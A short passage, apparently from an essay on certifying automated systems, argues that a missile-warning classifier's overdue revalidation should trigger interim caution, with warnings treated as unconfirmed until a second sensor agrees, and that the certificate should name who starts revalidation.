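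Missing a revalidation date also needs to have a consequence, or a testing backlog will extend the approval. Automatically withdrawing an overdue missile classifier could leave a gap in the warning system. Until the testers have finished, the certificate could instead require officers to treat the classifier's warnings as unconfirmed until a second sensor agrees, and to stop taking the absence of a warning as reassurance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* would also require the document to name who is responsible for starting the revalidation, so that nobody can let the date pass by assuming it was someone else's job.
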